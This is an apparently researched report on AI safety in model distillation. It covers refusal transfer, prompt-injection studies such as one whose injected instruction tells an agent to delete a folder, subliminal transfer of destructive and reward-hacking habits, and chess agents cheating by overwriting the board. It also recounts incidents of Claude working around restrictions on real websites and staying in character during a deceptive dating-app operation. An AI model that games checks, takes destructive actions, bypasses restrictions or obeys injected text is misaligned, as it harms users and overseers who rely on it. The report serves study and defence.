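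A version of the student with fewer trainable weights scored 39.1 with pictures but only 1.2 with text, so a developer who tested it with text alone would have missed the problem. The paper also reports 39.1, with the same margin of error, for a model trained on data that was only 10% harmful. The identical figures may be a reporting error, so it is unclear how much damage a small share of harmful data does.

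The repairs only partly worked. Training on about 2,000 harmless examples lowered the score with pictures from 70.7 to 40.8, while adjusting the model's internal states as it ran lowered it only to 50.4. Despite the paper's title, the model answered questions and did not operate tools, so the results don't show whether it would have taken harmful actions.

### Passing safety from teacher to student

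Shang and colleagues tried to transfer safety with on-policy distillation. Their teacher model, SafeLM-1.7B, was trained from the start on rewritten web pages. Its developers had turned moderately unsafe pages into safer text, and the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. A model trained this way keeps its refusals better during later training, but it is less capable.

The researchers combined two losses so that the student would learn the teacher's refusals without becoming equally weak:

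$$\mathcal{L}=0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{skill}}$$

*L*<sub>safety</sub> is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher on the student's answers to safety-related prompts. *L*<sub>skill</sub> is the ordinary loss on a separate set of instructions and answers. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over four tests, before and after the researchers trained the models on harmless mathematics problems. Every row except the first is a version of SmolLM2-1.7B.

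| Method | Before mathematics training | After mathematics training | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SafeLM as teacher, off-policy | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Teacher with ordinary safety training, on-policy | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| SafeLM as teacher, on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

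All the students looked safe just after distillation, before the mathematics training. Only the student that learned on-policy from SafeLM remained much safer afterwards, so both the choice of teacher and the method mattered. The method also worked across model families, though less well. Llama-3-8B's attack success rate after the mathematics training was 11.9% with SafeLM as its teacher and 16.7% with ordinary safety training alone.

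For the vision-language test, Shang and colleagues used the same text-only teacher and left the student's image encoder unchanged. The student, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had already received ordinary safety training. After training on ScienceQA, it complied with 8.8% of harmful requests, compared with 33.3% for the version trained without the teacher. It also kept more of its ability to read text in pictures, scoring 74.5% against 64.6%. These results suggest that a text-only teacher can help a student keep refusing harmful requests that include pictures.

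When at least 20% of the later training data were harmful, the student with transferred safety was about as unsafe as one with only ordinary safety training, though SafeLM itself stayed much safer. The experiments used only one safety-trained teacher and tested answers rather than actions. An agent would probably need practice refusing harmful tasks that involve tools, because a refusal learned in conversation may not carry over to tool calls.

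### Prompt injection in small agents

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or a file, to redirect it from its task. A student model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still follow these instructions, because the user's own request may be harmless.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, from Llama-3.2-3B to large closed models such as GPT-5.4, as agents that could run commands on a computer. Injected instructions succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with rates from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs, so models that resisted mostly did so by continuing with the original task.

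Smaller models are not always easier to redirect. In *INFUSE*, general knowledge scores were only weakly related to attack success. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found attack success rates of 47.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 42.5% for a compressed Qwen-2.5-14B and 27.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 464 participants, in which 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Again, a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. The competition's rates are not directly comparable with those in *INFUSE* because participants submitted many attempts and also had to hide the attack from the user.

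Some small agents resist prompt injection only because they are incompetent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that small models often failed on long web pages before producing usable output, which made the attacks look less effective. Small models identified the injected instructions in only 4.8% of cases, compared with 25.1% for closed models. Distillation could remove this accidental protection by teaching a student to handle long pages without teaching it to treat their contents as untrusted. None of these four studies measured the same student before and after it learned from a stronger agent, so the size of this effect is unknown.

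A model can also learn resistance from a copy of itself. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, had a model invent tasks with tools, solve them, and write instructions to inject into the tools' replies. An unchanged copy served as the teacher and saw only the clean replies. The student saw either the clean version or the one with injected instructions, and had to match the teacher's probabilities in both cases:

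$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h'_i)\big)$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the teacher's distribution for token *i* of run *τ*, *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the student's, and *h′<sub>i</sub>* is the preceding text in either version. Suppose a file's description contains an injected instruction to delete the whole folder. The teacher receives the description without that line and archives the file, so the student learns to archive it even when the line is there.

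With this training, the success rate of attacks against Gemma-4-12B on AgentDojo, a test of agents with tools, fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. The model's success rate on tasks without attacks fell by one point. An earlier method, SecAlign++, gave about the same protection but lowered success on those tasks by seven points. Models trained with earlier methods sometimes became too suspicious of tool replies. In one example, the user had authorised a password change that required a verification code. The original model used its tools to get the code and completed the change, while the version trained to resist injections stopped and asked the user for the code.

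The self-distillation method avoids much of this by including tasks in which the agent must follow legitimate instructions from a tool. Dhouib and colleagues tested it only against malicious instructions written without knowledge of the protected model, so an attacker who can study the model and adapt might succeed more often.

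## Unsafe habits that pass through filtered training data

A developer who suspects that a teacher has a bad habit can discard every run that shows the habit and train the student on the rest. Experiments since 2025 have found that the student may acquire the habit anyway. This is subliminal transfer (most papers call it subliminal learning), in which a trait passes from teacher to student through data that does not visibly show it.

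### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025, using a teacher that wrote only numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. They told the teacher, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
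3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and collected 10,000 valid ones.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on these replies, without telling it anything about cats.
5. They asked this student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student named cats more often than the original model did. After training on a million number lists, the Qwen students in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), vision-language students acquired animal preferences from numbers that a teacher had produced in an unrelated visual task, though the strength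 of the effect varied by animal and model.

In most of these experiments, the teacher and student were copies of the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls did not transfer when Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the teacher and a Qwen model as the student.

### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared base model matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ*θ<sub>T</sub>*. This changes the teacher's outputs on any given inputs by about *J*Δ*θ<sub>T</sub>*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs,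 its weights move by

$$\delta\theta_S\propto J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

Multiplying this by the teacher's own movement shows how far the two agree:

$$\Delta\theta_T^{\top}\,\delta\theta_S\;\propto\;\|J\,\Delta\theta_T\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. Suppose a model has two weights, and training it to like cats changed them by (3, 1). The student is then trained to match the teacher on a single unrelated output, which rises with the first weight and falls equally with the second, so *J* = (1, −1). The teacher's training changed this output by 3 − 1 = 2, so the student's weights move in proportion to (2, −2). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the two changes is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, which is positive. If *J* were (1, −3), the teacher's output would not have changed,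 and the student's weights would not move.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a related result for the trait itself in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. If a single training step produced the teacher, the student's first step does not increase the loss that the teacher's step reduced, and usually lowers it. These results assume identical starting weights, a teacher that has moved only slightly and a student that takes one small step. They don't guarantee that the student will acquire a noticeable amount of the trait, or that later steps will continue in the same direction.

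Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. They added three meaningless outputs to a small network for recognising handwritten digits and trained one copy, the teacher, on digits. A second copy, the student, started from the same weights and learned to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on digits, but it recognised 55.3% of them on average across 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

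The student's training steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, but only very slightly. Their average cosine similarity with the direction that would improve recognition was 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component in that direction from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs about as well as before. A developer could use this fix only for a trait they already know how to measure.

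The theorem does not cover the most common kind of distillation, in which the student has fewer weights than its teacher and so cannot start from the same weights. It comes closer to covering the MiMo-V2-Flash method, in which the teachers and the student derive from one model.

### How much the effect depends on the setup

According to Blank and colleagues, an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal states in a particular direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's states in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why number lists from one model usually have little effect on another.

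The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues taught a student model to prefer wolves. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The student named them in 50.4% when its system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of the small added set that LoRA trains. They conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA.

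Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a counterexample in which the small model Pythia-160M acquired a preference even when they trained all its weights. They also paired teachers and students that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and checked whether the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The student did so in 97% of runs in which teacher and student were the same Pythia model and in 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. In the runs where it did, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 2.5 points across architectures. A shared base is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without one.

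Tang and colleagues also found transfer through on-policy distillation, which took fewer steps than training on the teacher's numbers. Filtering the text would not be enough here, because the student writes the text and the signal is in the teacher's scores.

### A teacher trained to delete

Dang and colleagues tested whether an agent's habits can pass from teacher to student in a similar way. In their main experiment, both models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained the teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or producing reports. The prompt still listed the destructive tools, although no task called for them.

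The filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including variants of "delete", "purge", "wipe" and "clean". This removed many of the teacher's plans, such as one to delete the review file when the task was to record the outcome of an incident review. A typical surviving plan was to record the results of a load test with the `generate_report` tool.

The researchers repeated the process with three training seeds, and the filter left only 64, 245 and 127 plans. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal transfer typically need tens of thousands of examples. The plans may therefore carry a stronger signal than lists of numbers do, or a different kind.

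Dang and colleagues tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the agent could either destroy something or choose a milder action. They scored the first substantive action, so looking up information first did not count against the agent. They also trained two kinds of control student. The random control learned from a teacher trained on unrelated harmless tasks, and the format-matched control from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, but with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one.

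The first column of results below comes from single plans that were never executed. The other two come from agents that worked for up to eight turns in an environment that executed their tool calls and returned observations.

| Model | First action destructive, plan only | First action destructive, tools running | Runs that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
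| Random control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the effect in the first column does not come from the teacher's habit. The original model writes plans of about 65 words with three or four tool calls, while the trained teachers write about ten words and usually call one tool. A student that imitates them immediately commits to a single action, which is sometimes destructive. Once the agents could investigate first, the controls' first actions were almost as safe as the original model's.

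With tools running, the biased student's first action was destructive 20.0 percentage points more often than the format-matched control's, and its runs ended in destruction 22.7 points more often. Comparing the student with this control is a fairer measure of the habit than the larger gap between the student and the original model, because the control also destroyed things more often than the original model did.

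### How far the result extends

The three students' rates in the plan-only test varied widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Still, across five pairings of small models, 12 of 15 students chose destructive actions more often than their original models did. The rate also rose in larger models when teacher and student were the same size, from 3.8% to 33.1% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 6.6% to 22.8% for the 32-billion-parameter version. In the more usual arrangement, where an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained a 3-billion-parameter student, it rose from 3.6% to 16.6%.

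Students rarely chose destructive actions when a task prohibited them. On 20 such tasks, where for example an account was under a legal hold, the rate was nearly always 3% of trials or lower, although it reached 14.1% in one case. The students also remained about as capable as the original model. They scored 65.7% on a general knowledge test, compared with its 68.4%, and 73.2% in mathematics, compared with its 70.4%. A developer who checked only capability and obedience to explicit rules could miss the change.

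The evidence from realistic command-line work is weak. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to give every user full permission to read, change and run files (`chmod 777`), then replaced these permissions with stricter ones in the runs used to train the student. On TerminalBench, the student's first permission command gave full access in 2 of 26 tasks, while the original model's never did. The researchers used only one test seed, so this could be chance, and they do not base their claim on it.

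Dang and colleagues also trained teachers to destroy things mainly when a certain phrase appeared in the task. The students did not inherit this habit. The teachers may have learned it too weakly, since half their training examples involved no destruction. Dubiński and colleagues had more success with a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on number lists, their student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. So a hidden trigger can pass to a student, but their student was a copy of the teacher's base model and was trained on far more examples than Dang and colleagues' students.

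### How the filter can carry the signal

Dang and colleagues had a language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It recognised all five destructive test plans that contained no forbidden keyword. In the training data it flagged only one plan, which contained a `purge_records` call that the keyword filter had missed. After they removed that plan and retrained, the students' average rate was 41.8%, higher than the original 35.5%, so the missed call doesn't explain the effect.

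A reviewer who reads plans one at a time cannot see which plans a filter has removed. Suppose a teacher model writes plans for 20 tasks about old files and 20 about reports, and the filter removes any plan that mentions deletion. A careful teacher archives the old files, so all 40 plans pass. A teacher that tends to delete files mentions deletion in 18 of its plans for old files, so only 2 of those pass, along with the 20 for reports. All 22 remaining plans are harmless, but a student trained on them gets much less practice in handling old files safely than one trained on the full 40.

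The filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the three biased teachers' plans, but at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. The more of a biased teacher's plans the filter removed, the more destructive the student became. This does not prove that the missing plans caused the harm, because a teacher with a stronger habit loses more plans to the filter and may also pass on more of the habit by some other route. The habit still transferred at 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the plans.

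Missing examples alone also don't explain why a student would become more destructive than the original model, which rarely deletes anything. Researchers could test the idea by training a student on the format-matched teacher's plans for only the tasks that passed the biased teacher's filter. If this student also deleted more often, task selection would be at least partly responsible.

The other candidates also have problems. The short, abrupt style can't account for the whole effect, because the control students learned the same style. Copying the biased teacher's visible choice of actions should have made the student more cautious, because that teacher's surviving plans used milder tools than the format-matched teacher's. Dang and colleagues conclude that they cannot locate the signal. They suggest that it may not lie in any particular feature of the text, since training moves the student's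 weights towards the teacher's, as in the theorem.

Rewriting the data might help if the signal lies in the wording. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But paraphrasing the plans that survive filtering would not restore the missing tasks.

### Transfer from Llama to Qwen

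One of the five pairings had a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, which do not share a base model. The Qwen student chose a destructive first action in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2% before training. This increase suggests that subliminal transfer does not require a shared base model.

Qwen's increase of 9.3 percentage points may not be subliminal transfer. Training on a harmless teacher's short plans raised Llama's rate by 15.2 points in the same plan-only test, so the habit of immediately committing to one action could account for Qwen's whole increase. The right comparison would be a Qwen student of the format-matched teacher, but the paper's control students are all Llama models. One of the three Qwen students became less destructive than the original, with a rate of 3.6%.

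A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Dang and colleagues trained a Llama teacher to try the command `chmod` first for any file-permission problem, then removed every mention of the command from the student's training data. The Qwen student still came to try `chmod` first 45% of the time, up from 0%, while a Llama control student stayed at 5%. But the test had only 20 tasks.

Some real transfer between the two families is plausible. The theorem gives one condition under which the student moves towards the teacher, but it doesn't rule out transfer under others. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama student of a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. The same paper cites earlier work in which natural-language text carried traits between model families more readily than numbers did. An agent's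 plans are natural language, so they could contain clues that any model can learn from, even if a keyword filter and a human reader miss them.

### How much of a teacher's unsafe behaviour transfers

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how the student's behaviour changes as the teacher gets worse. They weakened a teacher's refusals by pushing its internal states away from its refusal direction, with more force in each version. Each version answered the same harmless prompts, drawn from a set of 1,000, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on its answers. The transfer ratio is

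$$\tau=\frac{S_{\text{weakened}}-S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}}-T_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *T* is the teacher's attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, *S* is the student's, and the control student learned from the unweakened teacher. A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the damage, and 1 means it inherited all of it.

| Force | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Its student | τ | Llama-2 7B teacher | Its student | τ |
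|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

Llama's students stayed safe until their teacher complied with nearly every harmful request, whereas Qwen's students became steadily less safe. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's original safety training was more robust, but two models are too few to confirm this. At the greatest force, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, so that row is less reliable.

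The control student rules out the possibility that any training on harmless answers would have weakened refusals this much. The signal may still have been visible in the teacher's answers. The researchers removed repetitive and failed answers but did not filter for tone, and a teacher with weakened refusals may also give fewer warnings when it answers harmless questions. They also did not test whether pushing the teacher's internal states in a random direction would have a similar effect. All the tests used chat requests, so the ratios may differ for agents that call tools.

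### Reward hacking learned from honest solutions

Filters sometimes miss signals that are easy to see. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the incorrect one as a special case. This is reward hacking, which means satisfying the check without doing the task properly.

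Researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its attempts. They generated ten solutions per problem, discarded every cheating solution with the help of a model-based judge, and checked the rest by hand. They then trained the same model on the 146 remaining honest solutions, without the instruction to cheat. The model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When they left the instruction in the training data, training on the same solutions made it cheat less.

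The filter had checked the programs but not the reasoning before them. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered working around a wrong test, then decided to write the correct program first. The student learned to think about the tests without being told to, which seems to have led it to cheat more often.

This was at least partly ordinary learning from visible text. The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions, and all of them cheated more than when the training data included the original instruction. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before this training, cheated less after it. Training on the programs alone would show how much the reasoning contributed, but the researchers had not yet tried this. They do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

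Filtering agent runs by outcome can also let unsafe habits through, because the teacher's thoughts stay in the data. For example, a developer might instruct a teacher to finish its tasks by any means necessary, keep only the runs that did no damage, and leave the instruction out of the student's data. In the thoughts that remain, the teacher could still be looking for ways around restrictions.

Removing the reasoning would not necessarily solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues used an agent that plays chess against a program it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They altered a teacher's internal states so that it tried to cheat in every game, then had it write 100,000 number lists. Students trained on its probabilities for those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students whose teachers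 were unaltered or randomly altered.

### Habits that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait through training, instructions or changes to its internal states. Dubiński and colleagues did so because more worrying traits, such as secretly favouring one person or organisation, are difficult to produce and measure reliably. The results show that such traits can transfer, but not how often this happens when a company distils an ordinary teacher.

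The theorem applies to both intended and accidental changes in the teacher's weights, but an accidental habit is likely to be milder than one that researchers trained for. Llama-2's students inherited almost nothing from a mildly weakened teacher, but Qwen's students were already less safe when their teacher complied with 23% of harmful requests. The effect should also be weaker when the student is smaller than the teacher, as it usually is. But developers may train on 100,000 runs or more, which could make a faint signal easier to learn.

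Tang and colleagues came somewhat closer to natural conditions by giving teachers a preference through documents that resembled ordinary training text. Teachers given documents with the statements of preference at the start were about as biased as those given documents with the statements at the end, but they passed on much less of the preference to their students. The strength of a teacher's habit is therefore not enough to predict how much of it a student will inherit.

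Accidental habits are also harder to study because they have no matching control. Dang and colleagues could train a second teacher that differed mainly in using reversible tools, but when a habit emerges somewhere in a company's own training, nobody has an otherwise identical teacher without it. If the student shows the same habit, it may have come from the teacher's filtered runs, the student's own earlier training, or visible examples that the filter missed.

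## The oversight a teacher has had and its student has not

Developers usually discover an agent's unplanned habits through incidents, tests or patterns in the usage records. The developer of a widely used teacher has made many such discoveries and acted on some of them. The student starts without this record, though it may inherit some of the fixes through its training data.

### What the record contains and where it is kept

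| Part of the oversight history | Where it lies | What the student can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and repaired habits | The teacher's weights | Some of them, if the training runs show them |
| Classifiers, permission rules and identity checks | Software around the teacher | Nothing, unless its own developer builds them |
| Usage monitoring and account bans | The teacher's online service | Nothing, and nobody can monitor a model that users run privately |
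| Test results and incident reports | Documents about the teacher | Ideas for tests, but no results that apply to it |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a team that monitors misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team detects and investigates suspicious activity, identifies who is responsible, bans the accounts and uses the findings to strengthen the company's safeguards.

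Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that refusals alone did not stop. A company had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised that all their members were real. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and the deception wasn't visible within any single conversation. In a few conversations, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Investigators uncovered the operation and banned its accounts. A student that had copied all of Claude's refusals would probably have played along too, and if the company had run that student on its own computers, investigators could not have stopped it by banning accounts.

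Distillation can't transfer a teacher's classifiers to its student, but they can affect what the student learns. When a classifier blocks the teacher's answers on a dangerous subject, a student trained on the remaining answers gets few examples of that subject, so it has less practice in the dangerous skill and may also have no practice in refusing.

### How an incident becomes a repair

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

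*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes a series of such events in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

That repair changed the test environment, not the model's weights, so later runs would not show a better habit. If a developer also retrained its model to stop at such restrictions, a student could learn this from later runs. But a student trained on earlier runs would keep the old habit, and its developer might never hear that the teacher had changed.

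Outside developers can turn a published incident report into a test, which they can't do with incidents a company keeps private. For example, a developer who reads about the police tip can check whether their own agent submits forms on real websites when it should stop.

### Students made by the teacher's own developer

A company that distils its own model can repeat all the teacher's tests on the student. It may want to skip some because it assumes a weaker student can't do anything the teacher can't. That assumption is a reasonable first guess for dangerous skills, although students occasionally outscore their teachers, but it is unreliable for habits. In Microsoft's error analysis, for example, the smallest Fara-1.5 model crossed critical points without permission at a rate of 3.0%, compared with 0.3% for its teacher.

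Published reports don't always show whether a company repeated the safety tests. Xiaomi's before-and-after table for MiMo-V2-Flash includes no safety results, so a reader can't tell how much the student learned from its safety teacher. Xiaomi may have run such tests and left them out.

Developers also sometimes give their smaller models fewer safeguards on purpose. In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude for early-stage work on making bird flu viruses better adapted to mammals. Classifiers block this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic describes as "weaker and less safeguarded". The company estimated that these models mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design.

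Matching safeguards to a model's abilities makes sense if the developer measures those abilities. Distillation can raise them sharply without changing the model's size. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a model distilled from a leading one can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the training exchanges contain little about either subject. A developer who chooses safeguards by a model's size, or relies on tests run before distillation, could therefore give the student safeguards that are too weak.

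### Open students made by outsiders

Outsiders who publish their work tend to disclose a lot about the training data. TOUCAN, SERA and OpenThoughts-Agent name their teachers and describe how tasks and runs were chosen. If a student shows a bad habit, someone with access to the runs can look there for its source. But these projects mostly measured whether the agents completed their tasks and did not compare how carefully the teachers behaved.

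Microsoft's reports on the Fara models contain more about safety, including the number of refusal examples in Fara-7B's training data and refusal test results for every model size.

These tests can cover only the faults that Microsoft knew about or thought to look for. The teachers were OpenAI models, so a complaint about one of them would normally have gone to OpenAI. Unless OpenAI shared or published the complaint, Microsoft would have had to find the same fault in its own model.

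A named teacher may also have had undisclosed teachers. Some of TOUCAN's runs come from Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. If this is true, a TOUCAN student may have habits from GPT-4o, and even complete documentation of TOUCAN would not have revealed this. Anthropic makes a similar allegation about versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Alibaba's Qwen, which many outsiders use as a starting point for their students.

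### Students made without consent

Anthropic made the first detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of Anthropic's terms of service. Its September report named more companies and gave much larger numbers. The table lists the campaigns for which Anthropic published a total.

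| Company | Period | Exchanges | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, answers that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
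| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Improved versions of coding sessions, judgments of answers |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, graded answers, cybersecurity skills |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |

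An exchange is one request and one answer, so an agent's run can contain dozens. If every run took 40 exchanges, Moonshot's first 3.4 million exchanges would make 85,000 runs, fewer than the 100,000 that Raoof and colleagues used to train their best student. Alibaba's 151 million would make nearly 3.8 million runs. These are rough upper estimates, because many exchanges had other purposes, such as grading answers or cleaning data.

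The purpose of the distillation affects what the student can learn. Runs of computer-use tasks can teach it where to click and, if the teacher stops before a purchase, when to stop. Grades teach it the teacher's preferences only about the answers the teacher was asked to judge. Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thinks the aim was probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, the student would learn a restriction that its teacher doesn't normally follow.

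In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The targets they listed included agentic functions, software engineering and customer service dialogue. They also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

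The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both teachers came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January of that year. The two teachers may have contributed only to later versions, or the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list. The inconsistency makes the advisory weak evidence of which teacher influenced which student, though it doesn't disprove the general accusation.

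In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new defences had cut harvested data by about 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), these measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own monitoring, so it could miss campaigns the company has not detected.

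Hiding the teacher's reasoning probably makes a student less capable, as removing it did in Shen and colleagues' coding experiments. The student could also learn less about safety. In the file-management example, the training data would still show the teacher archiving a file, but would no longer explain that the file had no backup and that archiving is reversible. The defences also don't affect data that companies collected before October.

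### Whether these students lack safeguards

Anthropic's claims about the safety of distilled models changed over the year. In February it called them "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards. In September it wrote that the safeguards "do not transfer", and in October that companies had released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards".

The September claim is true of classifiers, monitoring and account bans, which were never part of the model. It is too strong for refusals, since some students in published experiments learned refusals from a teacher. The October claim is about finished models, so outsiders can test it.

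A White House memo raised a different concern in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), presidential adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation can remove guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Testing whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks does not show whether it has lost those guardrails.

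The most detailed official test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of using Claude's reasoning to train its GLM models, though it doesn't single out GLM-5.2. The results were mixed:

- **Openly malicious cyber requests.** The model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly stated harmful purpose. It also refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.
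- **Agentic exploit development.** It never refused in 10 tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw.
- **Sensitive biology questions.** It answered more of them than the US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models.
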